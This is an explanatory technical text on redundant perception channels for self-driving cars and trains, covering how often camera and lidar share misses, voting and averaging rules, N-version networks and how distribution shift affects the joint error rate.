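### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

Cao and colleagues counted shared misses on real roads. They used *nuScenes* (2019), a public collection of driving recordings from cars with six cameras, lidar and radar. They ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) separately on the same scenes and checked, for each of 187,544 labelled objects, which of the two had found it. An object counted as found if the predicted box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled one by at least 0.3. (The overlap is the area that the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.)

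The miss rates (in per cent), the rate under independence, the correlation and the last column in the next table are all calculated from their counts.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ | Lidar misses that the camera finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 | 0.40 | 22 |
| Up to 10 m away | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.16 | 67 |
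| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 0.29 | 36 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 | 0.36 | 18 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 0.51 | 6 |
| Cars | 42.6 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 12.1 | 0.49 | 19 |
| Trucks | 50.6 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 14.8 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9 | 50.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 0.31 | 27 |
| Bicycles | 64.5 | 60.2 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 0.31 | 24 |
| Traffic cones | 53.0 | 55.5 | 38.7 | 29.4 | 0.37 | 30 |

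The camera channel finds only about a fifth of the objects that the lidar channel misses. It is most useful close to the car, where it finds two thirds of them, and nearly useless beyond 50 metres. That matters for the freight train, which needs hundreds of metres to stop, although a train would carry longer-range sensors than these cars do.

The camera also helps more with small objects. A traffic cone returns few laser pulses even at short range, but its colour and outline are clear in an image. Among nearby cones with fewer than five lidar points, the camera alone found about 67%. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows similar examples from nuScenes, where a system with added camera information found a cone, a construction vehicle and two pedestrians that a lidar detector missed. The examples are hand-picked, and in another, the camera information led the system to report the same construction worker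 several times.

The two sensors' misses are most correlated for trucks and cars. These are large enough for both sensors to detect easily when near and unobstructed, so the misses probably occur mainly when the vehicles are far away or hidden, which affects both sensors.

Distance alone explains only part of the shared misses. The overall figures imply that about 8% of the objects were within 10 metres, 42% at 10–30 metres, 29% at 30–50 metres and 21% beyond. If errors were independent within each of these bands, the two detectors would both miss 23.6% of all objects, compared with 21.3% under full independence and the 31.2% observed. Roughly three quarters of the excess over full independence therefore comes from differences between objects at similar distances, such as their size and how much of them is hidden. In the Littlewood–Miller model, the two sensors' difficulty functions have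 a clearly positive covariance even within distance bands.

The absolute rates depend heavily on what counts as a miss. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 metres wide, a detector that finds the person but places the box 40 centimetres to one side fails the overlap test. Cameras measure distance poorly, so many of the camera's misses may be errors of position. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) also tested TransFusion-L on pedestrians from the nuScenes validation set, but accepted any detection within 2 metres and used a lower confidence threshold. The detector found 85% of them, compared with 49% in the study by Cao and colleagues. For braking, detecting that someone is ahead matters more than locating them exactly, so the looser rule is closer to what a redundant system requires. The rule's effect on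 the correlation is hard to predict, and Kuznietsov and colleagues did not count shared misses.

A same-sensor comparison is also missing. Without a count of the misses shared by two lidar detectors, or by two camera detectors, it is unclear how much a second sensor adds beyond what a second network would. Cao and colleagues used six detectors, so they could have counted these shared misses without training anything.

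They did vary the strength of the camera channel. With the same lidar detector, the weakest of three camera detectors found 13% of the pedestrians that lidar missed, the middle one 19% and the strongest 27%. A stronger second detector helped more, as a stronger second classifier did in Machida's study of digit classifiers.

Evidence from datasets other than nuScenes is more limited. For the KITTI and Waymo driving data, Cao and colleagues report how often only the camera found an object (11.2% and 14.8% of pedestrians, 3.8% and 5.1% of cars), but not how often both detectors missed it. These camera-only rates are close to those on nuScenes. *VaLID* (2024) also found that camera detectors caught some objects in KITTI that a lidar detector missed, even though the lidar detectors were better overall. Cao and colleagues have not yet added radar, so their counts cannot show whether its different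 wavelength leads to fewer shared misses.

### Estimating sensor errors without labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of objects is expensive, and a fleet of cars records far more data than anyone can label. Mario Berk and Daniel Straub of the Technical University of Munich, with engineers from the car maker Audi, have studied what they can learn from agreement between the sensors, without labels.

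*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models a system that fails when more than half of its sensors err, and allows the errors to depend on each other. It lists objects of low reflectivity, strong gusts of rain and a low sun as causes of sensor errors. Such conditions last for several seconds, so they make a sensor err in many successive measurements. A car that waits for consistent readings before it brakes can ignore a one-off error, but not one that persists. The paper concludes that road tests can establish the reliability of such a system if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Its case study uses synthetic data, so it does not show how dependent the errors of real sensors are.

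Berk and Straub's later method estimates each sensor's error rate without labels. The simplest version of the idea needs three sensors that each report whether an object is present. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their error rates, and d₁₂ the rate at which sensors 1 and 2 disagree. If errors are independent,

d₁₂ = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), which is the same as 1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂).

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

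(1 − 2p₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃)/(1 − 2d₂₃).

The right-hand side contains only disagreement rates, which a car can record without knowing the correct answers. If all three sensors err independently on 10% of inputs, every pair disagrees on 18%, and the formula gives the correct error rate of 10%.

Shared errors make this calculation underestimate the error rate, because sensors that are wrong together also agree. If each pair had an error correlation of 0.4, about the value for camera and lidar on nuScenes, the pairs would disagree on only 10.8% of inputs, and the formula would give an error rate of 5.7% instead of the true 10%. Any method of this kind has to make an assumption about how errors overlap, and underestimating the overlap makes the sensors look safer than they are.

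The method had mixed results in two tests on real data. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, applied it to five sensors with an overlapping field of view. Its estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not exactly match those from labelled data. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, used Waymo data and obtained estimates close to the true values, but these changed considerably with other parameter settings. The method may be useful for noticing that a sensor has become worse, but it is too imprecise to prove a very low joint error rate.

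### What the sensors still share

Hidden objects are hard for every sensor that needs a clear line of sight. Kuznietsov and colleagues studied which pedestrians three camera detectors and three lidar detectors missed, and all six did worse on people who were partly hidden. Greater distance hurt the camera detectors more than the lidar detectors. The lidar detectors did worse on people who were standing, sitting or lying down than on moving people. This difference helps redundancy, because a person standing still is not especially hard for a camera. Mounting the sensors in different places also helps, since a parked van that hides a child from a sensor on the roof may not hide the child from one on the front corner of the car.

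Kuznietsov and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both optical sensors, camera and lidar. Both sensors may detect the scene behind a glass barrier but miss the barrier itself.

Different sensors do not remove errors that come from a shared labelling guide, because developers usually draw one set of three-dimensional boxes and train both the camera and lidar networks on it. The measured share of objects that both channels miss is also somewhat too low, because people label objects from the recorded data alone and cannot count an object that left no trace in any sensor.

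Shared calibration and timing errors are easier to overlook. Each channel needs its sensor's exact mounting angle to convert measurements into positions relative to the vehicle. Possenti and colleagues list vibration and heat as causes of calibration drift. If a bracket that carries both sensors turns by 0.5°, both channels misplace an object 50 metres ahead by 44 centimetres in the same direction. If the channels share a clock that is 50 milliseconds off, both misplace a car approaching at 20 metres per second by one metre. Comparing the channels does not reveal either fault, because their answers match.

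Engineers can avoid most of these faults with separate brackets, clocks, calibration runs and power supplies, as Gleirscher and colleagues propose for parts of their train. Dirt is harder to guard against, because spray from a lorry ahead covers every sensor on the front of the car.

### Separate subsystems, early fusion or cameras alone

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) of Intel argued for building one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar alone. He argued that a system that merges all three sensors into one channel depends on all of them working, and gave mud on the front camera and a large metal plate on the road that confuses the radar as examples of what could go wrong. With two complete subsystems, the car can continue on one when the other fails.

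Weast then multiplies the failure rates of the two subsystems, which assumes, without supporting measurements, that they fail independently. On nuScenes, the joint error rate for all objects is about 1.5 times the rate under independence. This factor is small only because misses are common in that test. If each channel misses 1% of objects and the correlation stays at 0.40, the factor is about 41, and adding the second channel reduces misses about 2.5-fold.

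In Weast's favour, he counts a miss as a failure only if it could lead to a crash, which excludes a missed object 50 metres from the side of the road. Many of the shared misses on nuScenes are far away, and a car has more chances to detect the object as it gets closer. The correlation within 10 metres is only 0.16. But a car at motorway speed needs more than 50 metres to stop, so distant misses count too at that speed. The right quantity to measure would be shared misses that could cause a crash.

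Developers who fuse early rely on the accuracy figures above. Weast himself called a single merged channel the traditional approach, and Cao and colleagues call camera-lidar fusion the dominant method for 3D object detection. The best fusion detector in their comparison scored 5.4 points higher than the combined outputs of two separate networks. This is good evidence that fusion is more accurate in ordinary conditions, but it is little evidence of how fusion performs when an input is wrong or missing, which is the case redundancy is for. A car could use a fused network for normal driving and a separate single-sensor channel as a check, although the two would share that sensor.

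Lidar can detect many objects that cameras miss. On nuScenes, the strongest of the three camera detectors that Cao and colleagues compared found 46% of the objects. The lidar detector found 60%, including 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed. Camera detectors have improved quickly, though, and the three in that comparison range from 29.8% to 55.0% in mean average precision. Cameras are also cheap. Tesla began to deliver cars without radar in 2021 and built its driver assistance around cameras. Elon Musk argued at the time that cameras are much more precise than radar, so when the two disagree it is better to improve the camera system than to merge them.

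A car that relies on cameras alone can still have several channels, but they can differ only in training data, architecture or camera position. Judging by the rotated digits, mounting the cameras in different places would probably lower the error correlation somewhat, but a low sun ahead dazzles every camera that faces forward.

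## Combining the channels' outputs

The rule that combines the channels' answers into one decision determines which coincident errors matter. A train that brakes when any channel raises an alarm hits an obstacle only if every channel misses it, whereas a train that follows the majority of three channels hits the obstacle if any two miss it.

### Four rules for three obstacle detectors

Suppose that three detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and raise a false alarm on 1% of clear images, and that all their errors are independent.

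| Rule | Errors that get through | Obstacles missed | Clear images on which the train brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if any detector reports an obstacle | Misses by all three, false alarms by any one | 0.006% | 3% |
| Brake if at least two do | Any error that two detectors share | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| Brake if the average probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.5 | Shared errors, and single errors made with high confidence | Depends on the probabilities | Depends on the probabilities |
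| Brake if the detectors disagree, or if all report an obstacle | Misses by all three, false alarms by any one | 0.006% | 3% |

The first and last rules are the same here, because whenever detectors disagree, at least one of them reports an obstacle. The rules differ when the task has more than two answers. With runway signs, for example, an error gets through only when all the channels give the same wrong answer, but the system hands over to the pilot whenever any one channel errs alone. Handing over also requires a safe fallback. A train can stop on the line, but a driverless car cannot simply switch itself off on a motorway.

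With an alarm rule, the number of detectors that must be right depends on whether the image shows an obstacle. If the train brakes when at least k of n detectors raise an alarm, at least k must be right when there is an obstacle. On a clear image, k false alarms stop the train, so at least n − k + 1 detectors must be right to prevent an unnecessary stop. For example, if an alarm from any of five detectors stops the train, one correct detector is enough to avoid a collision, but all five must be right to avoid an unnecessary stop.

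### Theory and measurement for five networks

If n channels each err with probability p, independently of each other, the probability that at least k of them are right is

P(k) = sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels from n. For the majority of three detectors above, this is 3 × 0.96² × 0.04 + 0.96³ = 0.9953, which leaves the 0.47% of misses in the table.

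Gottschalk and colleagues compared this formula with their groups of five separately trained networks, which read either the same image of a letter or five different views of a digit.

| Networks that must be right | Letters: published theory | Letters: measured | Digits: published theory | Digits: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| At least 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
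| At least 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| At least 4 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| All 5 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The networks do worse than independent ones when one right answer is enough, and better when all five must be right. An input on which exactly three networks are right adds to the first three rows of its column, and an input on which all five are right adds to every row. The values in a column therefore always add up to five times the networks' mean accuracy, so if dependence between their errors raises some rows, it must lower others by the same total. If the five letter networks always made their errors on the same inputs, every row would be 0.91, their mean accuracy.

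By the same count, the published theoretical values for the letters are wrong. They add up to 3.99, which corresponds to networks with 80% accuracy, but Gottschalk and colleagues state that they used 92.45%. With that accuracy, the formula gives 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.68. The measured 0.85 for all five is still higher than the theoretical 0.68, but the gap is much smaller than with the published 0.32. The column for the digits is consistent with their mean accuracy of 0.75.

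The last row describes the false alarms of a train that brakes when any detector raises an alarm. Five detectors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear images stop the train on 4.9% of them if the false alarms are independent, but on only 1% if they always coincide. The best set of detectors for this train would share all its false alarms and none of its misses. A loss that penalises shared errors of both kinds, like the one Gottschalk and colleagues used, would push such a train towards more false stops.

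### Majority vote against averaging

The benefit of a majority vote of three channels depends on how often all three err together, as well as on the correlation between pairs. If J is the joint error rate of each pair and T is the share of inputs on which all three channels err, then at least two channels err on a share 3J − 2T of inputs, because summing the pairs' joint error rates counts inputs with exactly two errors once and inputs with three errors three times. T can lie anywhere between 0 and J. For channels with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.24, J is about 0.0025, and the vote fails on between 0.25% and 0.74% of inputs. Once J exceeds a third of the individual error rate (a correlation of about 0.33), the vote can be worse than a single channel.

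In tasks with many classes, two wrong channels may give different answers, so the vote can also end in a tie. Rosales and colleagues broke ties at random when they tested 364 trios of ImageNet classifiers. With majority voting, most of the trios did worse than their best member. Averaging the class scores of the same trios gave clearly better results. A likely reason is that the trios combined strong networks with weak ones such as SqueezeNet, which is small by design. Under majority voting, two weak networks that make the same mistake outvote a strong one, no matter how high its confidence.

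Averaging takes confidence into account. If three detectors give an obstacle probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the vote is two to one for a clear track, but the average is 0.62 and the train brakes. The five digit networks show the same advantage. Their pooled answer was right on 89% of the digits, while at least three of the five were right on only 82%. (An actual vote would do somewhat better than 82%, because a digit can win with two votes if the other three are split.)

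Averaging is a good way to improve accuracy but a poor way to contain a fault, because one confident error can override two correct answers. If three channels give obstacle probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.01, the average is 0.47 and the train drives on, although two of the three detected the obstacle. A faulty channel that gave a probability of 0 for every image would cause this error repeatedly.

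Weighted voting is a compromise that gives more reliable channels more influence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares majority voting, weighted voting, "soft" voting (which uses the networks' probabilities) and weighted soft voting on a system of three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0). When attackers altered the images to fool the networks, single networks became much less accurate, while the three-network system lost less accuracy, particularly with weighted soft voting. The weights have to come from data, and a network that is reliable on ordinary images may not be reliable on unusual ones.

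### Varying the model, the input or both

A designer with two channels can vary the model, the input or both. Machida works out what each option should achieve if the system needs only one channel to be right. Let f be the error rate of each model. The overlap α is the share of one model's errors that the other repeats on the same image. β is the chance that a model that errs on one image of a scene also errs on another image of the same scene, for example from another camera.

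- **Two models, one input.** Both err with probability αf.
- **One model, two inputs.** Both answers are wrong with probability βf.
- **Two models, two inputs.** The first model errs on its image with probability f. With probability β, the second image is also one that the first model would get wrong, and the second model then errs with probability α. Otherwise, the second model errs at the rate it has on images that the first gets right, (f − αf)/(1 − f).

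With f = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the failure rate is 0.10 when only the model varies, 0.08 when only the input varies, and 0.055 when both vary, compared with 0.2 for a single model and 0.04 under independence. Machida also prints a shortened formula that gives 0.06 instead of 0.055. Rearranging the formulas shows that varying both gives a lower failure rate than varying only the model whenever α is larger than f, meaning that errors coincide more often than chance, as they usually do.

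The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the second image is typical of its group. If fog made the first model fail, the second image probably shows fog too, which makes the second model more likely to fail than it is on average. Machida also describes three-channel systems, which decide by majority and so fail when two channels err.

Using one model twice leaves only one network to train and maintain. Machida's group gives an example on the Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* page. A random forest, a support vector machine and a convolutional network all misread the same 2 of 980 handwritten zeros. When the convolutional network alone was given noisy and slightly rotated copies of the images, there was only one zero that it misread every time. These counts are too small to show that either method is better.

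### When do two boxes agree?

A voter can easily compare "obstacle" with "clear", but lists of boxes are much harder to compare because two correct detectors rarely draw exactly the same box. Engineers usually count two boxes as agreeing if they have the same label and their overlap, as defined earlier for the camera and lidar boxes, exceeds a threshold. For two equal boxes of width w, one shifted sideways by d, the overlap is (w − d)/(w + d). A threshold of 0.8 allows a shift of only a ninth of the width, or about 4 pixels for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. A threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of a third of the width, which is enough for the voter to treat two people standing close together as one.

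Agreement based on box overlap is not transitive. Consider three boxes of the same size, with B a quarter of a width to the right of A, and C a quarter of a width to the right of B. The intersection over union is 0.6 for A and B and for B and C, but only 0.33 for A and C. At a threshold of 0.5, whether the voter counts one object or two can depend on which boxes it compares first.

Nagao and Machida tested three rules on their simulated driving images: keep every box that any channel reports, keep boxes that at least half of the channels report, or keep only boxes that all channels report. They ran either one detector on images from up to five camera positions or up to five different detectors on the same image. The joint error rate in the table again counts errors by object, averaged over the images. The other columns give mean average precision.

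| Channels | Joint error rate | Any channel | At least half | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| One detector, five cameras | 9.7% | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Four detectors, one camera | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five detectors, one camera | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Using five cameras halves the joint error rate, but every combination rule gives worse output than the centre camera alone. This is partly because Nagao and Machida scored all the boxes against the objects' positions in the centre camera's image, and the same car appears in a different part of the image from a camera 60 centimetres to the side. Without any combining, the detector scored 0.522 with the centre camera but only 0.206 with the leftmost camera. A real system would have to convert all boxes to positions on the road before comparing them,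 which adds calibration errors.

Nagao and Machida also bound the reliability of any rule, which is at least the share of objects that all channels get right and at most the share that at least one gets right. For three different detectors, these limits are 70.0% and 93.2%. A rule would reach the upper limit only if it chose a correct channel whenever there was one.

Trajectories are harder still to combine, because the average of two good trajectories can be a bad one. If one channel plans to pass a stopped car on the left and the other on the right, the average path runs into the car. Selecting one whole trajectory avoids this, but a large difference between two trajectories does not show that either is wrong. The safety constraints in BMW's system, described earlier, avoid the problem because they do not require the channels to produce matching paths.

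### Three networks that look for the track

An obstacle detection system on a train must also identify the track the train is on. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines three networks that mark the pixels belonging to that track. Two of them, VGG16-UNet and MobileNet–SegNet, were about equally accurate, and the third, a small network with about 500,000 weights, was somewhat less accurate. The test used 2,328 images from a railway line in Norway.

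The study compares two rules for combining the three networks' masks. One selects the most confident network's whole mask. It picked the best of the three masks on 56.9% of the images, the middle one on about a third and the worst on just over 10%. The other takes a majority vote for each pixel. The resulting mask was better than the best single mask on 32% of the images and better than the middle one on almost 85%. It was worse than the worst mask on only 13 images, and then by no more than 0.01 in overlap. Pixel voting works well when the networks make different mistakes, for example when each marks a different patch of ground beside the rails.

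Choosing by confidence failed on one image from a dark tunnel. MobileNet–SegNet found no track and was 100% confident, so the rule selected its empty mask, even though the other two networks had found parts of the track.

To catch such cases, the study multiplies the confidence of the combined mask by the average overlap between the three pairs of masks. If the result is below 0.56, the train should slow or stop. In the tunnel, the two pairs that include the empty mask have an overlap of 0, so the average cannot exceed 0.33 and the train slows. A single network that finds no track therefore always slows the train, even if the other two agree perfectly. But identical wrong masks have an overlap of 1, so the calculation does not lower their confidence.

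The threshold of 0.56 is where the curve for mask quality crosses the curve for the share of images the system accepts. This gives safety and availability equal weight although their scales are not comparable, so an operator would need a better reason for choosing it. Raising the threshold improved the masks only slightly. Overlap can also hide the most serious error. At a switch, two networks may follow different branches and still agree on most pixels, because the track nearest the train fills most of the mask. The study acknowledges that it needs a measure of distance from the track's centre line and that its test images are mostly simple.

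### Driving with damaged detectors

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested a voter on a simulated car that follows other vehicles along one lane. The channels were three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector. The researchers also made damaged versions by randomly changing network weights, to imitate memory faults or attacks. The voter output a box if two channels gave it the same label and their boxes overlapped by more than 0.8. Otherwise it gave no output, and the car kept its speed and acceleration. The researchers simulated ten drives with each combination.

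| Healthy networks | Damaged networks | Runs with a collision | Frames in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 71–77% |
| 1 | 1 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 55–63% |
| 0 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 or 7 of 10 | 29–33% |
| 0 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 57% |

A majority vote among three networks masked one damaged network in all 20 runs (ten for each of two combinations). A pair of one healthy and one damaged network did not mask the damage, and its first collision came on average at about frame 65, earlier than with a damaged network alone (frames 89 to 119). The car starts in motion close behind another vehicle. When the two channels disagree, the voter gives no output and the car drives on, so giving no output is not a safe state here. Braking on disagreement would probably have prevented many of these collisions but also caused many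 unnecessary stops.

The experiment provides little evidence about natural coincident errors. The healthy networks never caused a collision, and Wen and colleagues damaged each network separately, so any overlap between the faults arose by chance. The experiment also covers only one short route on one map, and with no collisions in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about one run in seven.

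## What distribution shift does to engineered diversity

A voter can only choose among the answers it receives, so a redundant system's reliability depends on how often all its channels are wrong on the same input in use. Developers mostly measure this on test images that resemble the training images. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used in training, as when a train that ran all summer encounters November fog or a car moves to a city with different signs.

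After a distribution shift, the channels' joint error rate may no longer be low, even if they still tend to err on different inputs.

### Two channels in fog

Suppose that two obstacle detectors are each wrong on 0.1% of images in clear air and on 20% in fog, and that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. In clear air both are wrong on one image in a million, and in fog on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If 5% of the images show fog, the joint error rate is

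0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0020.

Each channel's overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. If the channels failed independently over all inputs, their joint error rate would be the square of that, about 0.00012. The actual joint rate is about 17 times higher. Nearly all the joint errors occur in fog, where both channels' difficulty functions are high. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of fog.

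| Images with fog | Error rate of each channel | Joint error rate | Multiple of the rate under independence | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 45 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 17 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0% | 1 | 0 |

Going from 5% to 30% fog multiplies the joint error rate by six, while the multiple falls from 17 to 3.3 and the correlation drops slightly. Only the weather has changed, but an engineer who looked at just the last two columns would conclude that the channels had become more diverse.

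The manageable kind of shift changes only how often each condition occurs. A developer who has measured the joint error rate separately in clear air and in fog can calculate the total for any climate by weighting the two rates by how common each condition is there. A single rate from a mixed test set can't be adjusted this way, because it holds only for that set's mix of conditions.

The method cannot estimate failure rates for a condition that the test set lacks, such as snow. Its estimates also become more optimistic as the categories get coarser, because a category such as "fog" combines easier and harder conditions. If half the foggy images show light fog, with an error rate of 5%, and half show dense fog, with an error rate of 35%, the average is still 20%, but both channels are wrong on (0.05² + 0.35²)/2, or about 6.3%, of the foggy images instead of 4%.

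### Photographs with simulated damage

A shift can also affect some networks far more than others. Rosales and colleagues tested twelve ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs and on copies with a corruption called Lines, one of four they chose to imitate everyday problems such as an obstruction or liquid on a lens. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 35.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 80.9% to 61.3% for a ViT-B/16 transformer.

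Even if these two networks made independent errors, both would be wrong on about 5% of the ordinary photographs and about 25% of the corrupted ones, so their joint error rate would still rise fivefold.

Real networks' errors are correlated: on ordinary ImageNet photographs, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Under Lines, the correlation between the two networks tested here cannot exceed 0.58, because their joint error rate cannot exceed the transformer's own error rate of 38.7%. So a lower correlation after the corruption might only reflect one network becoming much worse than the other.

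The accuracies alone put firm limits on the joint error rate. It can never exceed the lower of the two individual error rates, and it can never be less than their sum minus 100%. For three pairs from the same test:

| Pair | Error rates, ordinary photographs | Error rates, Lines | Lowest possible joint rate, Lines | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 24% and 25% | 65% and 78% | 43% | 51% | 65% |
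| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 24% and 19% | 65% and 39% | 4% | 25% | 39% |
| ViT-B/16 and DeiT-base, another transformer | 19% and 17% | 39% and 36% | 0% | 14% | 36% |

Even if two transformers always failed together, they would both be wrong on 36% of inputs, compared with 43% for two ResNet-50s whose errors overlapped as little as arithmetic allows. On this corruption, replacing a fragile network with a more robust one reduces shared failures more than any amount of diversity between fragile networks.

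Accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have identified the fragile networks. EfficientNet-b7 was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on those photographs (74.8%) but reached 51.1% under Lines, compared with 35.0% for the ResNet-50. The smallest transformer, with 28 million weights, outperformed a convolutional network with 83 million, 55.3% to 51.9%. Rosales and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for resilience than size or accuracy. That is probably right for this test, although the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from differences in how developers trained the networks.

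The test of 364 trios was then repeated on shifted images. Under corruption, the average accuracy of a trio's members predicted the trio's gain over its best member better than attribution diversity or disagreement did.

The trios' members did give more varied wrong answers after the shift. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, the trio of different architectures scored 0.51 on its errors for ordinary photographs and 0.77 under Lines, while the trio trained for different predictions rose from 0.46 to 0.69. No image can score above 1, so if these figures are averages over images, the members of the trio of different architectures disagreed on at least 77% of its errors under Lines. A system that hands over whenever its channels disagree would have caught those errors.

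It would also have handed over unnecessarily far more often. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.37 on images that the mixed trio got right. Disagreement therefore remains a usable warning under this shift, but it causes more unnecessary stops.

The same paper tested negative correlation learning (NCL) on ensembles of three ResNet-50s. Four versions penalised agreement between members and differed in how they merged the answers (average, median, geometric mean or majority vote). A fifth switched the penalty off for members that were wrong. None of the five was more resilient to the corruptions than separately trained networks. A sixth version, which mixes the ensemble's loss with the members' own losses (generalised NCL, described earlier), had a clear advantage on three of the four corruptions.

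The penalty weight in these tests was only 0.2, because training on ImageNet failed at larger values. By Zou's formula for squared error, that weight would increase the spread of three networks by at most about 15%. So the five failures show that a weak penalty does not help, but strong ones could not be tested. The sixth version's success is harder to interpret. Rosales and colleagues suggest that its two objectives conflict less than accuracy and diversity do. If so, the gain came from better training. Since they measured the merged answer, the joint error rate may or may not have improved.

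### Agreement on the line

A network's ordinary accuracy often predicts its accuracy after a shift, although the Lines test was an exception. On a graph of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, the points for many networks often lie close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for pairs of networks. A pair's agreement is the share of images on which both networks give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring it takes no labels.

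"Agreement-on-the-Line" examined more than 20 shifts and hundreds of networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. Whenever accuracy on shifted data fell on a line when plotted against accuracy on the original data, agreement between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. Pairs with different architectures also fell on the agreement line.

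The lines are straight only on a probit scale. This replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For CIFAR-10 photographs with synthetic fog, the fitted lines on that scale are

shifted accuracy = 0.834 × ordinary accuracy − 0.228

shifted agreement = 0.870 × ordinary agreement − 0.239.

In a hypothetical example, two pairs of networks are all 95% accurate on ordinary photographs. The first pair agrees on 95% of the photographs, as two copies with different starting weights typically might. The second pair is more diverse and agrees on 93%. In both pairs, channel B corrects channel A in at most half of the disagreements, which limits the share of A's errors that B can correct.

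| | Ordinary photographs | Synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each network | 5% | 12.6% |
| First pair: disagreement | 5% | 11.7% |
| First pair: A's errors that B corrects, at most | 50% | 46% |
| Second pair: disagreement | 7% | 14.8% |
| Second pair: A's errors that B corrects, at most | 70% | 59% |

Disagreement grows roughly in step with the errors. Diversity persists in fog, but the joint error rate still rises with the individual ones. For the first pair, the joint rate is at least 2.5% on ordinary photographs and at least 6.8% in fog.

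The second pair keeps a smaller advantage, whose size depends on the fit. If accuracy and agreement followed exactly the same line, the limits in fog would be 50% and 63%. Either way, on average and on shifts where the line holds, a pair's disagreement after the shift follows from its disagreement before it, so a different architecture helps in fog only as far as it already made the networks disagree on ordinary photographs. These are upper limits because some disagreements are between two wrong answers, and such disagreements probably become more common as errors do.

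The pattern also gives a developer a way to estimate accuracy in new conditions without labels. The steps are:

1. Measure the accuracy of several networks, and the agreement of each pair, on labelled images of the familiar kind.
2. Measure the agreement of the same pairs on unlabelled images from the new conditions.
3. Fit a line to the agreement figures on the probit scale.
4. Apply its slope and height to the accuracy of each network to predict its accuracy in the new conditions.

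Where the pattern holds, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true values on average. Two channels give only one point, and fitting a line takes at least two. But networks saved at different stages of one training run also fall on the line, so they can supply more points with little extra computation.

The pattern has exceptions that matter for safety. On microscope images of cancer tissue (Camelyon17), the line explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy and less of the variation in agreement. On wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), it explained about 74% and 42%. Networks that were equally accurate on familiar cancer images differed widely on new ones. Among tests without a planted misleading feature, training networks to disagree on unlabelled data (D-BAT) also made its largest gain on tumour images from a new hospital. This makes sense,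 because searching for a different network gains little if all networks of equal ordinary accuracy lose the same amount on new data.

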